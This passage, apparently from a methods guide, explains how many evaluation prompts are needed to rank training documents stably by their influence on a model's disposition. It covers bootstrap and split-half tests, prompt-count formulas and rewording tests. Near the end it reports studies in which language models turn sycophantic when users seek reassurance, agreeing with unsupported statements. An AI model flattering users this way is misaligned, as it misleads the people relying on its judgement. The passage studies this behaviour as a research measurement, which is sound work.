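The disposition scores have variance V, of which RV reflects real differences between documents and (1 − R)V is noise from the choice of prompts. Every bootstrap draw starts from these scores, noise included, and adds fresh noise with a variance of about (1 − R)V. Each set of bootstrap scores therefore has a variance of (2 − R)V. Any two sets have the original scores in common, so their covariance is V, and their correlation is

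V / ((2 − R)V) = 1/(2 − R)

If R is 0, and the ranking contains nothing but noise, two bootstrap rankings still correlate at about 0.5. Two disjoint halves have only the real differences in common. The noise variance in each half is 2(1 − R)V, because it contains half as many prompts, so the correlation is

RV / (RV + 2(1 − R)V) = R/(2 − R)

This is 0 when R is 0, as it should be.

| Reliability R | Two disjoint halves | Two bootstrap draws | A bootstrap draw and the original |
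|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The formulas apply to correlations between scores, and Spearman's correlation is usually slightly lower. Split halves are therefore the right tool for measuring agreement between rankings, and the bootstrap for measuring uncertainty about single documents.

The problem affects the closest precedent for this kind of test. In *What is different between these datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) looked for the examples most responsible for a difference between two datasets, such as the credit records of low-risk and high-risk borrowers. They kept one dataset fixed and drew five bootstrap versions of the other. For each version, they listed the 50 most influential examples in the fixed dataset and used Kendall's correlation to compare their order with the original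 ranking. The agreement was high, and they concluded that their explanations were robust.

But even when the scores are only noise, a bootstrap ranking and the original correlate at about 0.71, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.5. The agreement the study found should be compared with roughly that figure rather than zero. The comparison is rough because the study's influence scores also depend on a classifier trained on the resampled data. The study used no language model or prompts, so it is a precedent for the procedure but doesn't provide evidence about dispositions.

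Any overlap between prompt sets has a similar effect. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a correlation of 0.978 between results from two sets of 5,326 and 3,986 harmful prompts. The smaller set is the larger one minus some of the prompts that the model refused, so it contains about three-quarters of the larger set's prompts. If the scores were plain averages, noise alone would produce a correlation of about √(3,986/5,326), or 0.87. The paper warns about the overlap. Results varied far more across three separately drawn samples of 2,000 prompts. A standardised difference in influence between two groups of training examples ranged from −1.04 to 0.20, so even its sign depended on the sample.

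### Near-ties

Bootstrap intervals for single documents are less reliable where many documents have almost the same score. Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that the standard bootstrap generally gets the distribution of a rank wrong when items are tied or nearly tied.

Every bootstrap draw starts from the observed scores, so gaps that arose by luck carry over as if they were real. Hall and Miller work through a case with five items that are exactly tied, where each should have an average rank of 3. Suppose one item happens to score one standard error too high and the others are exactly right. The bootstrap then gives that item an average rank of 1.95 and understates the variance of its rank, at 1.4 instead of 2.

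Training-data attribution ranks thousands of documents using a few dozen prompts, so its top ranks are especially likely to change when the prompts are resampled. Hall and Miller found a similar problem in a genetic dataset with 6,319 genes and 30 observations. They concluded that if someone repeated the experiment, the top gene would probably fall outside the top twenty, even if its measured association were just as strong, because so many other genes could overtake it by chance.

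Inclusion frequencies have the same problem. Suppose 5,900 documents have normally distributed scores that are pure noise, and k is 50. A random document has a 0.8 per cent chance of entering any one top-50 list, but the documents in the original top 50 would appear in about 26 per cent of the resampled lists on average, and the top-ranked document in around 60 per cent. An inclusion frequency is therefore not the probability that a document belongs on the list, and a moderate value is very weak evidence that it does.

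Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer prompts each time than the set contains. The added noise in each draw keeps small accidental gaps from determining the order. They applied it to a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results, for which the standard bootstrap gave 95 per cent intervals averaging more than 14 places wide. Drawing only 35.5 per cent as many exam results made the intervals 58 per cent wider, and the widest covered 81 per cent of the possible ranks. Hall and Miller offer a formula for choosing how many to draw, but for very long lists they suggest showing the results for several sizes of draw, since the choice amounts to deciding how small a gap should count.

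Hall and Miller also question using the same draw for every item, which they call the synchronous bootstrap. In the genetic data, many of the leading genes rose and fell together, which made the synchronous intervals narrower. They preferred to resample each gene separately when the dependence between genes is weak. Separate resampling seems a poor default for training documents. Two near-copies of the same web page get almost the same score on every prompt, and separate draws would create false differences between them. Resampling whole columns keeps such documents together, and separate draws can be used to check whether the intervals are too short.

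### Subsampling

Inclusion frequencies can also be computed by repeatedly drawing half the prompts without replacement. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, developed this approach for problems such as finding, among thousands of genes, the few that affect vitamin production. They run the selection method on many random halves of the data and keep the items selected in a large share of them. They report that about 100 subsamples are enough and that cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.9 for this share tend to give similar results.

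They expect the bootstrap to behave similarly. For averages, this is because the full-set average lies midway between the averages of the two halves, so each half's average differs from it by half the gap between them. The variance of that difference is about σ_e²/m, the same as for a bootstrap draw. With only six prompts, the match is loose. Over all 20 possible sets of three prompts, A enters the top two 56 per cent of the time, B 98 per cent and C 46 per cent, compared with 67, over 99 and 33 per cent for the bootstrap.

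The advantage of subsampling is that it comes with a limit on false inclusions. If each half-sized set selects q of n documents, and the researcher keeps those selected at least a fraction τ of the time, the expected number of wrongly kept documents is at most

q² / ((2τ − 1)n)

If 50 of 5,900 documents are selected on each subsample of prompts, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's upper bound on the expected number of irrelevant documents that pass the selection-frequency cutoff is 2.1 for a cutoff of 0.6 and 0.5 for a cutoff of 0.9. Their proof requires the irrelevant documents to be statistically interchangeable, which training documents surely aren't.

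Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed that requirement by always using both halves of each split. If a document is selected in at least 90 per cent of the half-sized sets, it is selected in both halves of at least 80 per cent of the splits. The two halves share no prompts, so a document selected by luck will rarely reach that figure. In their version, the same limit applies to documents whose chance of entering the top-50 list from a half-sized set is no better than average. It still assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the population, which is doubtful for a list that one person wrote. It also covers only errors from the choice of prompts, not flaws in the attribution method.

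Using both halves also saves work, because 500 random splits give 500 measurements of split-half agreement and 1,000 half-sized rankings for the inclusion frequencies. Shah and Samworth point out that these frequencies describe half-sized sets and are generally biased for the full set. In the six-prompt example, a cutoff of 0.9 would keep only B, although A has the highest score.

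## How many prompts a stable ranking needs

A split-half test on 44 prompts measures how well the rankings from two sets of 22 agree. Researchers usually want to know how well the rankings from two full sets of 44 would agree, and how many prompts they would need for good enough agreement. One formula gives both numbers for the ranking as a whole, but the top-k list needs a separate calculation and usually many more prompts.

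### Extrapolating from a pilot

The formula follows from the definition of reliability. With m prompts, the ratio of real variance to noise variance in the disposition scores is

R/(1 − R) = m σ_d²/σ_e²

This ratio is proportional to m, so doubling the number of prompts doubles it. Solving for the reliability of a set λ times as large gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910 to predict how lengthening a test would change its reliability:

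R_λ = λR / (1 + (λ − 1)R)

The correlation r between two halves estimates the reliability of one half. The full set is twice as large, so setting λ to 2 gives its reliability:

R = 2r/(1 + r)

Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts m* needed for a target reliability R*:

m* = m × R*(1 − R) / (R(1 − R*))

Suppose the scores from random halves of the 44 misalignment questions had a median correlation of 0.6. The reliability of the full set would be (2 × 0.6)/(1 + 0.6), or 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take three times as many prompts, or 132, because the ratio of real variance to noise variance would have to rise from 3 to 9.

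| Split-half correlation, 22 against 22 | Reliability of all 44 | Prompts for 0.9 | Prompts for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 792 | 1,672 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 297 | 627 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 132 | 279 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 50 | 105 |

High targets are expensive. In the third row, a reliability of 0.99 would take 1,452 prompts.

The answer is also sensitive to errors in the pilot. If the true split-half correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.6, a reliability of 0.9 would take 198 prompts, and if it were 0.7, only 85. The jackknife gives a rough margin of error by measuring how much m* changes when each prompt is left out in turn. The ordinary bootstrap exaggerates reliability here, because copies of the same prompt can land in both halves. Very small pilots are almost useless for estimating m*. The six-prompt example in the previous section had a reliability of 0.07, which implies that more than 700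 prompts are needed for 0.9, but that estimate is too imprecise to plan a study around.

### Where the formula misleads

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that new ones are as varied and informative as the old. Adding two rewordings of each of the 44 questions would bring the total to 132 prompts, but would add much less information than 88 new questions. Questions generated by a model have the same problem if they repeat a few themes, and it is harder to notice.

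The new prompts must also come from the same population in the same proportions. In the career-advice study, Paulo and colleagues found that models gave misaligned answers more often to questions about safety and harm than to other types. Adding mostly such questions, because they are easy to write, might make the ranking more reliable but change the mix of behaviour it measures.

The formula applies to correlations between scores, not ranks, and the two can be very different when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that 59 of the 5,900 career-advice conversations have true scores 20 standard errors above the rest, and the other 5,841 all have the same true score. The scores from two halves of the prompts would correlate at about 0.8, and the formula would give a reliability of 0.89 for the full set. Spearman's rank correlation between the halves would be only about 0.03, because the order of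 the other 99 per cent is random. Putting 0.03 into the formula would give an estimate of about 6,500 prompts for a rank correlation of 0.9, but no number of prompts could raise it that high.

Gradient sizes can also be heavy-tailed across prompts. If one of the 44 prompts has a much larger gradient than the others, so that its scores vary ten times as widely, it contributes 70 per cent of the noise variance. The half that contains it will then give a different ranking from the other half. Adding prompts helps less than the formula predicts if a few of the new ones also have very large gradients.

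Comparing smaller groups of the pilot prompts is a simple way to check the formula. If halves of 22 correlate at 0.6, the formula predicts that disjoint groups of 11 should correlate at about 0.43 and groups of 5 at about 0.25. If the measured correlations don't match these predictions, extrapolating beyond 44 prompts isn't safe. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) uses a similar check to decide how many models to train. It divides 1,000 trained models into disjoint groups, estimates influence separately within each group, and plots the average rank correlation between groups, which quickly approaches 1 as group size increases. The noise there comes from the choice of models, but the same plot works for prompts.

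### The top-k list

A reliable ranking can still have an unstable top-k list, because the list depends on the few documents near the cutoff.

Take two documents whose true disposition scores differ by d. On single prompts the difference between their scores varies, with a standard deviation of s. Over m prompts the average difference has a standard error of s/√m, so the probability that the prompt set puts the two documents in the wrong order is about

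Φ(−d√m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a gap of d = 0.1s, this is about 25 per cent with 44 prompts and 2 per cent with 400. Two independent sets of 44 prompts would disagree about the order 38 per cent of the time.

| Gap d | Wrong order, 44 prompts | Wrong order, 132 prompts | Wrong order, 400 prompts | Prompts for a 5 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
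| 0.5s | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 11 |
| 0.2s | 9% | 1% | under 0.1% | 68 |
| 0.1s | 25% | 13% | 2% | 271 |
| 0.05s | 37% | 28% | 16% | 1,083 |
| 0.01s | 47% | 45% | 42% | about 27,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts needed. Near-copies are a partial exception because their s is small, so even a small gap can be clear.

The number of prompts needed for a stable list therefore depends on how crowded the cutoff is. Let g be the number of documents per unit of score near the cutoff. If the noise is roughly normal and independent between documents, two independent sets of m prompts will produce lists that differ in about

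0.56 g σ_e/√m

documents each. If 100 documents have true scores within one standard error of the cutoff, about 28 places in the list will go to different documents. If only ten do, about three will. The length of the list matters only because it determines where the cutoff falls.

Even with a reliability of 0.9, the top of a ranking can be unstable because the scores are crowded together. If the scores are normally distributed, rankings of 5,900 conversations from two sets of 44 prompts, with a reliability of 0.75, share about 32 per cent of their top 59 conversations (the top 1 per cent). With 132 prompts in each set, the reliability is 0.9 and the overlap is 54 per cent. With 1,452, the reliability is 0.99 and the overlap is 85 per cent.

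Estimating g from a pilot is hard because noise changes the spacing of the scores. Extrapolating from the lists is easier. The share of documents that differ should fall in proportion to 1/√m, so if the lists from two halves of 22 prompts differ in 40 per cent of their documents, getting down to 10 per cent takes 16 times as many prompts, or 352. This method underestimates the remaining difference when the lists differ a lot. In the normal example, it predicts that going from 44 to 132 prompts would cut the difference from 68 to 39 per cent, but the correct figure is 46 per cent.

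Changing the cutoff can sometimes reduce the number of prompts needed. If the pilot shows a wide gap in scores after the 30th document but closely spaced scores around the 50th, a stable top 30 may need far fewer prompts than a stable top 50. Some gaps in a pilot are due to chance, so the researcher should choose the new cutoff before collecting more prompts and test it only on the new ones.

### A guarantee from work on tracing distilled models

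The swap probability relies on a normal approximation and covers only one pair at a time. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that has neither limitation for the related problem of identifying which of several "teacher" models wrote the responses used to train a "student" model. Their method, SCOUT, measures the distance between the student's grammatical patterns and each candidate teacher's on every prompt, averages the distances, and picks the closest candidate.

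Suppose that the true teacher wins on a full bank of prompts. Let γ be the smallest average margin by which it beats any of the other K − 1 candidates, and let L be the widest range of that margin across single prompts. For m prompts drawn at random from the bank without replacement, the probability that a different candidate wins is at most

(K − 1) exp(−2mγ²/L²)

To keep this probability below ε, it is enough to use

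m ≥ (L²/2γ²) ln((K − 1)/ε)

prompts. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of bounded quantities can stray, to each competitor and adds up the probabilities. Jang and colleagues stress that this guarantees stability and not correctness, since it assumes that the full bank gives the right answer. They also point out that the closest competitor determines how many prompts are needed, however far behind the others are.

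SCOUT needed few prompts when tested on 12 public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1. The team used ten candidate teachers and four banks of 200 prompts, and drew 2,000 random subsets of each size. On one bank of maths problems, the average score identified the right teacher for all 12 models in 40 per cent of five-prompt subsets, 82 per cent of 20-prompt subsets and 98 per cent of 50-prompt subsets. On the other three banks, it did so in at least 95 per cent of 20-prompt subsets.

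More prompts didn't always help. With one set of conversation prompts, a competing method called DistillDetect identified the right teacher for all 12 models in 14 per cent of five-prompt subsets but in none of the 100-prompt subsets. Its average score favoured the wrong teacher for some models, and that error appeared more consistently in larger samples.

The proof also applies to training documents because disposition scores are also averages over prompts. A top-50 list from 5,900 conversations is stable if none of the 50 swaps places with any of the other 5,850, so there are 292,500 pairs to consider instead of nine. The number of prompts needed grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, so keeping the risk of a swap at 5 per cent takes roughly three times as many prompts.

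The gap is a much bigger problem because the 50th and 51st of 5,900 documents are usually almost tied, while the winner among ten candidate teachers may be well ahead. Even with a fairly generous gap of 0.1s and a range of 6s, the bound requires about 28,000 prompts, so it is of little use for planning document rankings. Requiring exactly the same 50 documents every time is usually unrealistic, but a target such as 40 shared documents out of 50 allows for some swaps at the cutoff.

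### Measurements from data selection

The most detailed measurements of how list stability changes with the number of examples come from work on choosing training data for a task. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* ranks web documents by their similarity to a set of target examples. For each text, it finds the 20 or so neurons in each layer of a language model that respond most strongly, then measures how many of them a document shares with each target. A document's score is the average over the targets, so it has the same form as a disposition score, although it measures similarity and not influence.

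The targets came from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. From a pool of 10,000 items, the team drew sets of 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000, with five random draws of each size, and used each set to rank the same one million web documents. Spearman's correlation was at least 0.999 between rankings from sets of the same size, and between each of these rankings and the one from all 10,000 items. The top 20 per cent, or 200,000 documents, changed more than the ranking as a whole.

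| Targets per draw | Jaccard between draws | Jaccard with all 10,000 | Documents that differ between draws | Predicted from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.920 | 0.940 | 8,300 | – |
| 500 | 0.951 | 0.965 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.970 | 4,400 | 3,600 |
| 2,000 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| 5,000 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 1,300 | 1,200 |

The last column applies the 1/√m rule, corrected for the limited pool. Two draws of 5,000 from 10,000 items share about 2,500 items, which makes their rankings agree more than rankings from separate samples would. Two draws of 200 share only about four, so the first row is close to a test on separate samples. The Jaccard values varied by about 0.01 between draws. Given that variation, the predictions fit well, which is some evidence that the rule works for real rankings.

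The study concludes that about 200 examples are enough, which seems right for its purpose. But its list is very long, and the study doesn't report how stable the top 50 or the top thousand would be. Its scores also have short tails because a document can share at most all of its neurons with a target, whereas gradient-based influence scores have no such limit.

*RACE*, which ranks neurons by their importance for programming problems, found that a shorter list converged more slowly. With 100 problems, the top 1 per cent of neurons had a Jaccard index with the list from all 378 problems of 0.82 in the feed-forward layers and 0.93 in the attention layers. These figures somewhat overstate the stability, because the 378 problems include the 100.

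Other studies vary the number of target examples but measure only how well a model performs after training on the selected data. In *TRIM*, Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use the model's attention and internal representations to select training examples whose words play a similar role to words in the target examples. They chose 5 per cent of about 270,000 general instruction examples to improve Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and repeated the selection with different numbers of targets.

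| Target examples | GSM8K accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27.4% |
| 8 | 28.4% |
| 10 | 29.5% |
| 20 | 30.3% |
| 50 | 29.8% |
| 100 | 30.2% |

Accuracy levels off at around 20 targets. Five targets gave about three-quarters of the possible gain over the 18.2 per cent accuracy from a random 5 per cent of the data.

Many different selections can teach a model the same skill, so accuracy can level off while the list keeps changing. Level accuracy therefore doesn't show that 20 prompts produce a stable list. Nagaraj and colleagues also tested ten targets in which each question was paired with the answer to another question, and accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, to 27.3 per cent. Since accuracy changed so little when all ten answers were wrong, it is unlikely to reveal moderate changes in the list.

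The plateau also came later when the targets were more varied. In a second experiment, the team selected half of a collection of 262,000 maths examples from 13 sources, using the same number of targets from each source. Average accuracy on three benchmarks related to those sources rose from 38.6 per cent with 13 targets to 43.1 with 52, 47.1 with 130 and 48.1 with 260. With 13 targets, the method did worse than random selection, which scored 40.5 per cent. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with mixed targets needing larger samples.

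*Optimsyn* (2026), which uses influence scores to guide the writing of synthetic training data, found an even later plateau. It used between 100 and 1,273 target questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and performance on medical tests improved until the number of questions reached about 800. This result is also about accuracy, so we can't infer from it how many questions would make the ranking stable.

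### Why a disposition probably needs more

HellaSwag items all have the same format and test the same skill, so one item is a fairly good substitute for another. Prompts for a disposition are usually more varied. The misalignment questions range from kitchen fires to ruling the world, and a document that makes bad advice more likely on one question may have no effect on another. This variation raises σ_e², and the number of prompts needed rises in proportion to it.

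Many dispositions also show up only on some prompts, and a prompt that never triggers the behaviour may add only zeros to the score matrix. Suppose only a fraction π of prompts are informative and the gap between two documents is small compared with s. The average gap is then multiplied by π but the standard deviation only by √π, so the number of prompts needed is multiplied by 1/π. A behaviour that appears on a fifth of prompts needs about five times as many prompts. Choosing only prompts that trigger the behaviour would save effort, but the ranking would then apply only to prompts of that kind.

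*CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, offers a parallel from evaluation. Its overall ranking of systems settled at about 200 test items. Random subsets of that size gave rankings with an average correlation of 0.987 with the ranking from the full English set of 496. The ranking on one behaviour, "calibrated challenge", needed at least 300 items. That behaviour was relevant in only 6 to 29 per cent of conversations, depending on the system.

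Sampling and grading completions add noise as well, which the HellaSwag study avoids because it only runs the model on fixed texts. With c completions per prompt, the noise variance of a disposition score is roughly

(σ_p² + σ_c²/c)/m

where σ_p² comes from real differences between prompts and σ_c² from sampling and grading. For a fixed total of completions, more prompts with fewer completions each is the better choice. If the two variances are equal, replacing 44 prompts of ten completions with 110 prompts of four more than halves the noise at about the same computing cost. Each prompt still needs at least two completions if, as in the career-advice study, the weights depend on differences between grades of the same prompt.

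There is little direct evidence on dispositions, and it is mixed. Half of the 44 misalignment questions were enough for filtering the career-advice data, but samples of 2,000 prompts gave conflicting results for refusal. Neither result shows how many prompts are enough for dispositions in general, so each study has to estimate its own number.

### A procedure

1. **Fix the rule.** Before scoring anything, choose the measure of agreement, the target, the largest number of prompts and the number of times to check. One possible rule is to stop when random halves of the prompt set share a median of at least 40 of their top 50 documents, or at 400 prompts, with no more than two extensions.
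2. **Run a pilot.** Draw about 40 or 50 prompts at random from the intended source and save every per-prompt score. If the disposition is rare, start with more.
3. **Estimate.** Use the Spearman-Brown formula if the whole ranking matters, and the 1/√m rule if only the top-k list does. Compare smaller groups of prompts to see whether the extrapolation holds, and plan for the cautious end of the jackknife's margin.
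4. **Extend.** Draw the new prompts in the same way and in the same proportions as the pilot. Keep the ones that give odd results.
5. **Check again.** First compare the ranking from the new prompts alone with the pilot ranking, then repeat the split-half test on everything.
6. **Stop by the rule.** If the set reaches the limit without meeting the target, report the agreement it did reach.

The comparison in step 5 tests the forecast. Scores from two separate prompt sets with reliabilities R₁ and R₂ should correlate at about √(R₁R₂). If the 44-prompt pilot has a reliability of 0.75, then a set of 88 new prompts should have a reliability of 0.86, and the two sets of scores should correlate at about 0.80. A correlation of 0.5 would suggest that the new prompts differ from the old ones or that the pilot was unrepresentative. Collecting more prompts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between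 these explanations.

The limit on checks in step 1 matters because agreement fluctuates as prompts are added. Someone who tests after every ten prompts and stops at the first success will tend to stop when agreement is high by chance, so the reported agreement will be too high. If frequent checks are unavoidable, a final set of fresh prompts not used to decide when to stop gives a fair estimate.

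## Testing whether rewording the prompts changes the ranking

Resampling and extending a prompt set both keep each prompt's wording fixed, so neither shows whether rewording the same questions would change the ranking of training documents. To test this, a researcher can reword the prompts, score the documents again and compare the rankings. This comparison is difficult because the model usually gives a different answer to a reworded prompt, and sometimes shows a different kind of behaviour.

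### Setting up the test

Two or three rewordings per prompt are enough to start with. They should change the vocabulary, sentence structure and order of the information, but not what the user wants. For example, "What's the way to extinguish an oil fire in a frying pan?" is a fair rewording of "How do I put out a pan of burning oil?" "My pan is on fire, help!" is a different prompt, because it adds an emergency that could change the answer.

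Small shifts of this kind are easy to miss, so at least two people should compare each rewording with its original before any scoring begins. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) provide a good example in *AfriSyCo*. To test whether users can talk language models out of correct answers, they wrote 36 follow-up messages in six African languages. Two independent native-speaker reviews of each message checked its meaning, how natural it sounded and how certain the speaker seemed. The reviews agreed on whether to accept or revise 29 of the 36. Some messages sounded too sure or not sure enough, and some hinted that the suggested answer was wrong, which would have changed the experiment. The team settled every disagreement before running the models.

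Everything except the wording should stay fixed, including the attribution method, the sampling settings and the number of completions per wording. If the originals get ten completions each and the rewordings only five, the rewordings' scores will be noisier, and that noise will look like an effect of wording. The judge should also see the original question each time, so that a new phrasing can't directly influence the grade.

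### Keeping the answer or asking again

There are two ways to run the test, and they answer different questions.

A fixed-answer test keeps the completions and grades from the original prompt and changes only the prompt's wording. The behaviour measure f then measures how strongly the model favours the same answers after the new wording. This shows whether the explanation of a given answer depends on the prompt's phrasing, which matters most when investigating an answer the model has already given.

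In a new-answer test, the researcher has the model respond to the reworded prompts and grades the new completions. This shows whether phrasing the prompts differently from the start would have produced a different ranking, which is usually the more important question for a disposition.

Running the test with both fixed and new answers helps show why the ranking changed. If it changes only with new answers, the rewording probably affected the ranking by changing what the model wrote. If it changes even with fixed answers, the rewording affected the gradients directly.

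In the fixed-answer test, the model may assign the old answer a low probability after a rewording, and unlikely text tends to produce larger gradients. A few such prompts could dominate the average and reorder the documents. Reporting the average log-probability of the answers before and after rewording would show whether they became less likely, and repeating the comparison with every prompt's gradient scaled to length one would show whether the larger gradients affect the ranking.

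### Three agreements to compare

A correlation of 0.8 between the original and reworded rankings is hard to interpret by itself, because new completions alone would have lowered it somewhat. The new-answer test therefore needs two reference points. An evaluator can split the prompts into random halves, rank the documents with one half, and compare that ranking with three others: one from the same prompts reworded and, as reference points, one from the same prompts with new completions and one from the other half. All four rankings then use the same number of prompts and completions.

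The earlier variance decomposition predicts how the three agreements should differ, once it has a separate term for wording. With m prompts, the noise variance of a disposition score is

(σ_p² + σ_w² + σ_c²/c)/m

where σ_p² now comes from the question asked, σ_w² from its wording and σ_c²/c from the c sampled completions. Suppose these are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the variance of the documents' true scores is 0.05, and each half contains 40 prompts.

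| Second ranking | What differs from the first | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, new completions | Completions | 0.93 |
| Same prompts, reworded | Completions and wording | 0.80 |
| Other half of the prompts | Completions, wording and questions | 0.53 |

Each correlation is the share of variance that the two sets of scores have in common, so the successive drops, starting from 1, measure how much each source of variation contributes. Resampling the completions accounts for 7 per cent of the variance, wording for 13 per cent and the choice of questions for 27 per cent. Without the first row, a reader would attribute the whole fall from 1 to 0.80 to wording, although about a third of it comes from resampling the completions. The subtraction works only for correlations between scores. With top-k overlap, the order of the three figures is still informative, but the differences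 between them aren't shares of variance.

Phrasing has little effect on the ranking if rewording the prompts lowers agreement no more than sampling new completions does. If rankings from reworded versions of a prompt agree as poorly as rankings from different prompts, phrasing accounts for nearly all the variation between prompts.

When one language model writes all the rewordings, they may share a style that the originals lack. If the rankings from two sets of rewordings agree much better with each other than with the ranking from the originals, that shared style may explain the difference.

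### Why wording could matter

Most of the evidence comes from attributing single outputs. Grosse and colleagues (2023) found that training texts were influential when phrases matching the prompt came before phrases matching the completion, but their influence fell to nearly zero when the order was reversed. A rewording that moves a key phrase from the completion into the prompt could therefore change which documents score highly. The study also found that the most influential texts for larger models resembled the query more in theme and less in wording.

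In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) fine-tuned Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) on one short text at a time and measured how the probability of other texts changed, without using gradient approximations. The texts used invented names so that the model couldn't already know the facts. Training on "A is a B" and "all Bs have a C" barely changed the probability of "A has a C", and had about as little effect on "A does not have a C". They concluded that the effects showed "strong word dependence and weak meaning dependence". When the same facts appeared in the prompt, the model drew the right inferences much more often.

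Because these effects come from actual training, sensitivity to wording can't be only a flaw in influence functions. How the model learns may itself depend on wording, and if so, an accurate attribution should reflect that. But one short text is an extreme training set, and the result may not carry over to a model trained on thousands of documents.

A more recent comparison suggests that shared words explain only part of an influence ranking. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 queries, once by EK-FAC influence and once by BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists had only 11 per cent of their documents in common, though that is about a hundred times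 the chance level.

Less reassuringly, the better approximation, which uses the Hessian, moved influence closer to word matching. Agreement between the two was only 1 per cent when the team used plain gradients. It also ranged from almost complete to none across queries. Anders and colleagues attributed the loss on the prompt and response together, so the prompt's words directly affect the score. A rewording test should therefore compute f on the completion alone.

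### Tracing known documents with altered queries

Two attribution studies from 2026 systematically changed the queries. Both tested whether a method could find one known source document, so they didn't measure how stable a ranking is for a disposition.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that don't exist and trained nine open models on them. They asked the models short questions about each article, either plainly or in one of four altered forms, and gave the answers to a ranking method. The table shows how often each of three methods ranked the right article, or an accepted variant of it, in the top ten. The methods are the best of 11 text-search baselines; SteerFuse, which combines text search with the model's internal activations; and ScoringModel, a ranker trained on examples of answers and their sources.

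| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Content words replaced through a code | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect or multi-step | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

Indirect questions cut recall by more than three-quarters for every method. But asking indirectly is a more severe change than paraphrasing, and none of the methods estimates influence.

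The model also answered each altered question afresh, and some of the changes in recall must come from those answers. One text-search method used only the answer, so only differences in the answers can explain why, on Qwen3-8B, it found the right article for 30.8 per cent of plain questions, 43.0 per cent of coded ones and 11.4 per cent of indirect ones. Some misses may not be ranking errors, because if the model got an indirect question wrong, the article may not have been the source of its answer.

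In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a test that includes influence functions. They trained a small language model (82 million parameters) on Wikipedia text, had another model rewrite randomly chosen training passages, and attributed each rewritten version. They also extended In-Run Data Shapley, which sums each training example's estimated contribution to the query over all training steps. The original method assumes plain gradient descent, whereas theirs is for Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates according to past gradients. The table gives the average rank of the original passage among about 1,000, where 1 is best and random ranking would give about 500.

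| Method | Partly identical text | Ordinary paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase | Same topic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 1 | 170 | 328 |
| In-Run, Adam | 3 | 7 | 97 | 69 |
| In-Run, gradient descent | 166 | 150 | 193 | 233 |
| Influence function | 141 | 152 | 153 | 150 |

Word matching is almost perfectly accurate until the words change, and then its accuracy drops sharply. The Adam version does nearly as well on an ordinary paraphrase and loses less accuracy when the wording changes further. How much rewording matters therefore depends partly on the attribution method, and accounting for the optimiser seems to help.

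The influence function's average rank for the source passage barely changes with rewording, staying between 141 and 153, but only because the function ranks the source poorly from the start. Ding and colleagues nevertheless call its behaviour unstable. An average can hide large changes in single trials, and a steady rank for one passage doesn't mean that the other 999 kept their order. There is also no strong reason to expect the original passage to rank first for a query that is only similar in topic.

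### Rewordings that change the disposition

Rewording a prompt can change how the model behaves, in which case a change in the ranking may be correct. The clearest examples involve sycophancy.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models the same situations in eight framings. One framing was neutral. Others made the user sound confident, hesitant, distressed or in need of reassurance, or told the model to judge independently. Requests for reassurance often made the models more sycophantic, and instructions to judge independently tended to make them less so. For each situation, the team computed the share of pairs of framings that got different verdicts. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.234 on a set of statements with unsupported assumptions, close to the 0.25 that would result if exactly one framing got a different verdict from the other seven on every statement.

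These framings add information about the user, so most of them would fail a check that rewording preserves the prompt's meaning. To separate the effect of the added information from that of the wording, Huang and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each of three cues. They found that the cue mattered far more than its phrasing. Asking for reassurance raised agreement with the unsupported statements by 22.4 percentage points in the original wording and by an average of 19.8 in the paraphrases. Across two datasets, five of the six effects kept their direction, and the sixth was close to zero with both the original wording and the paraphrases.

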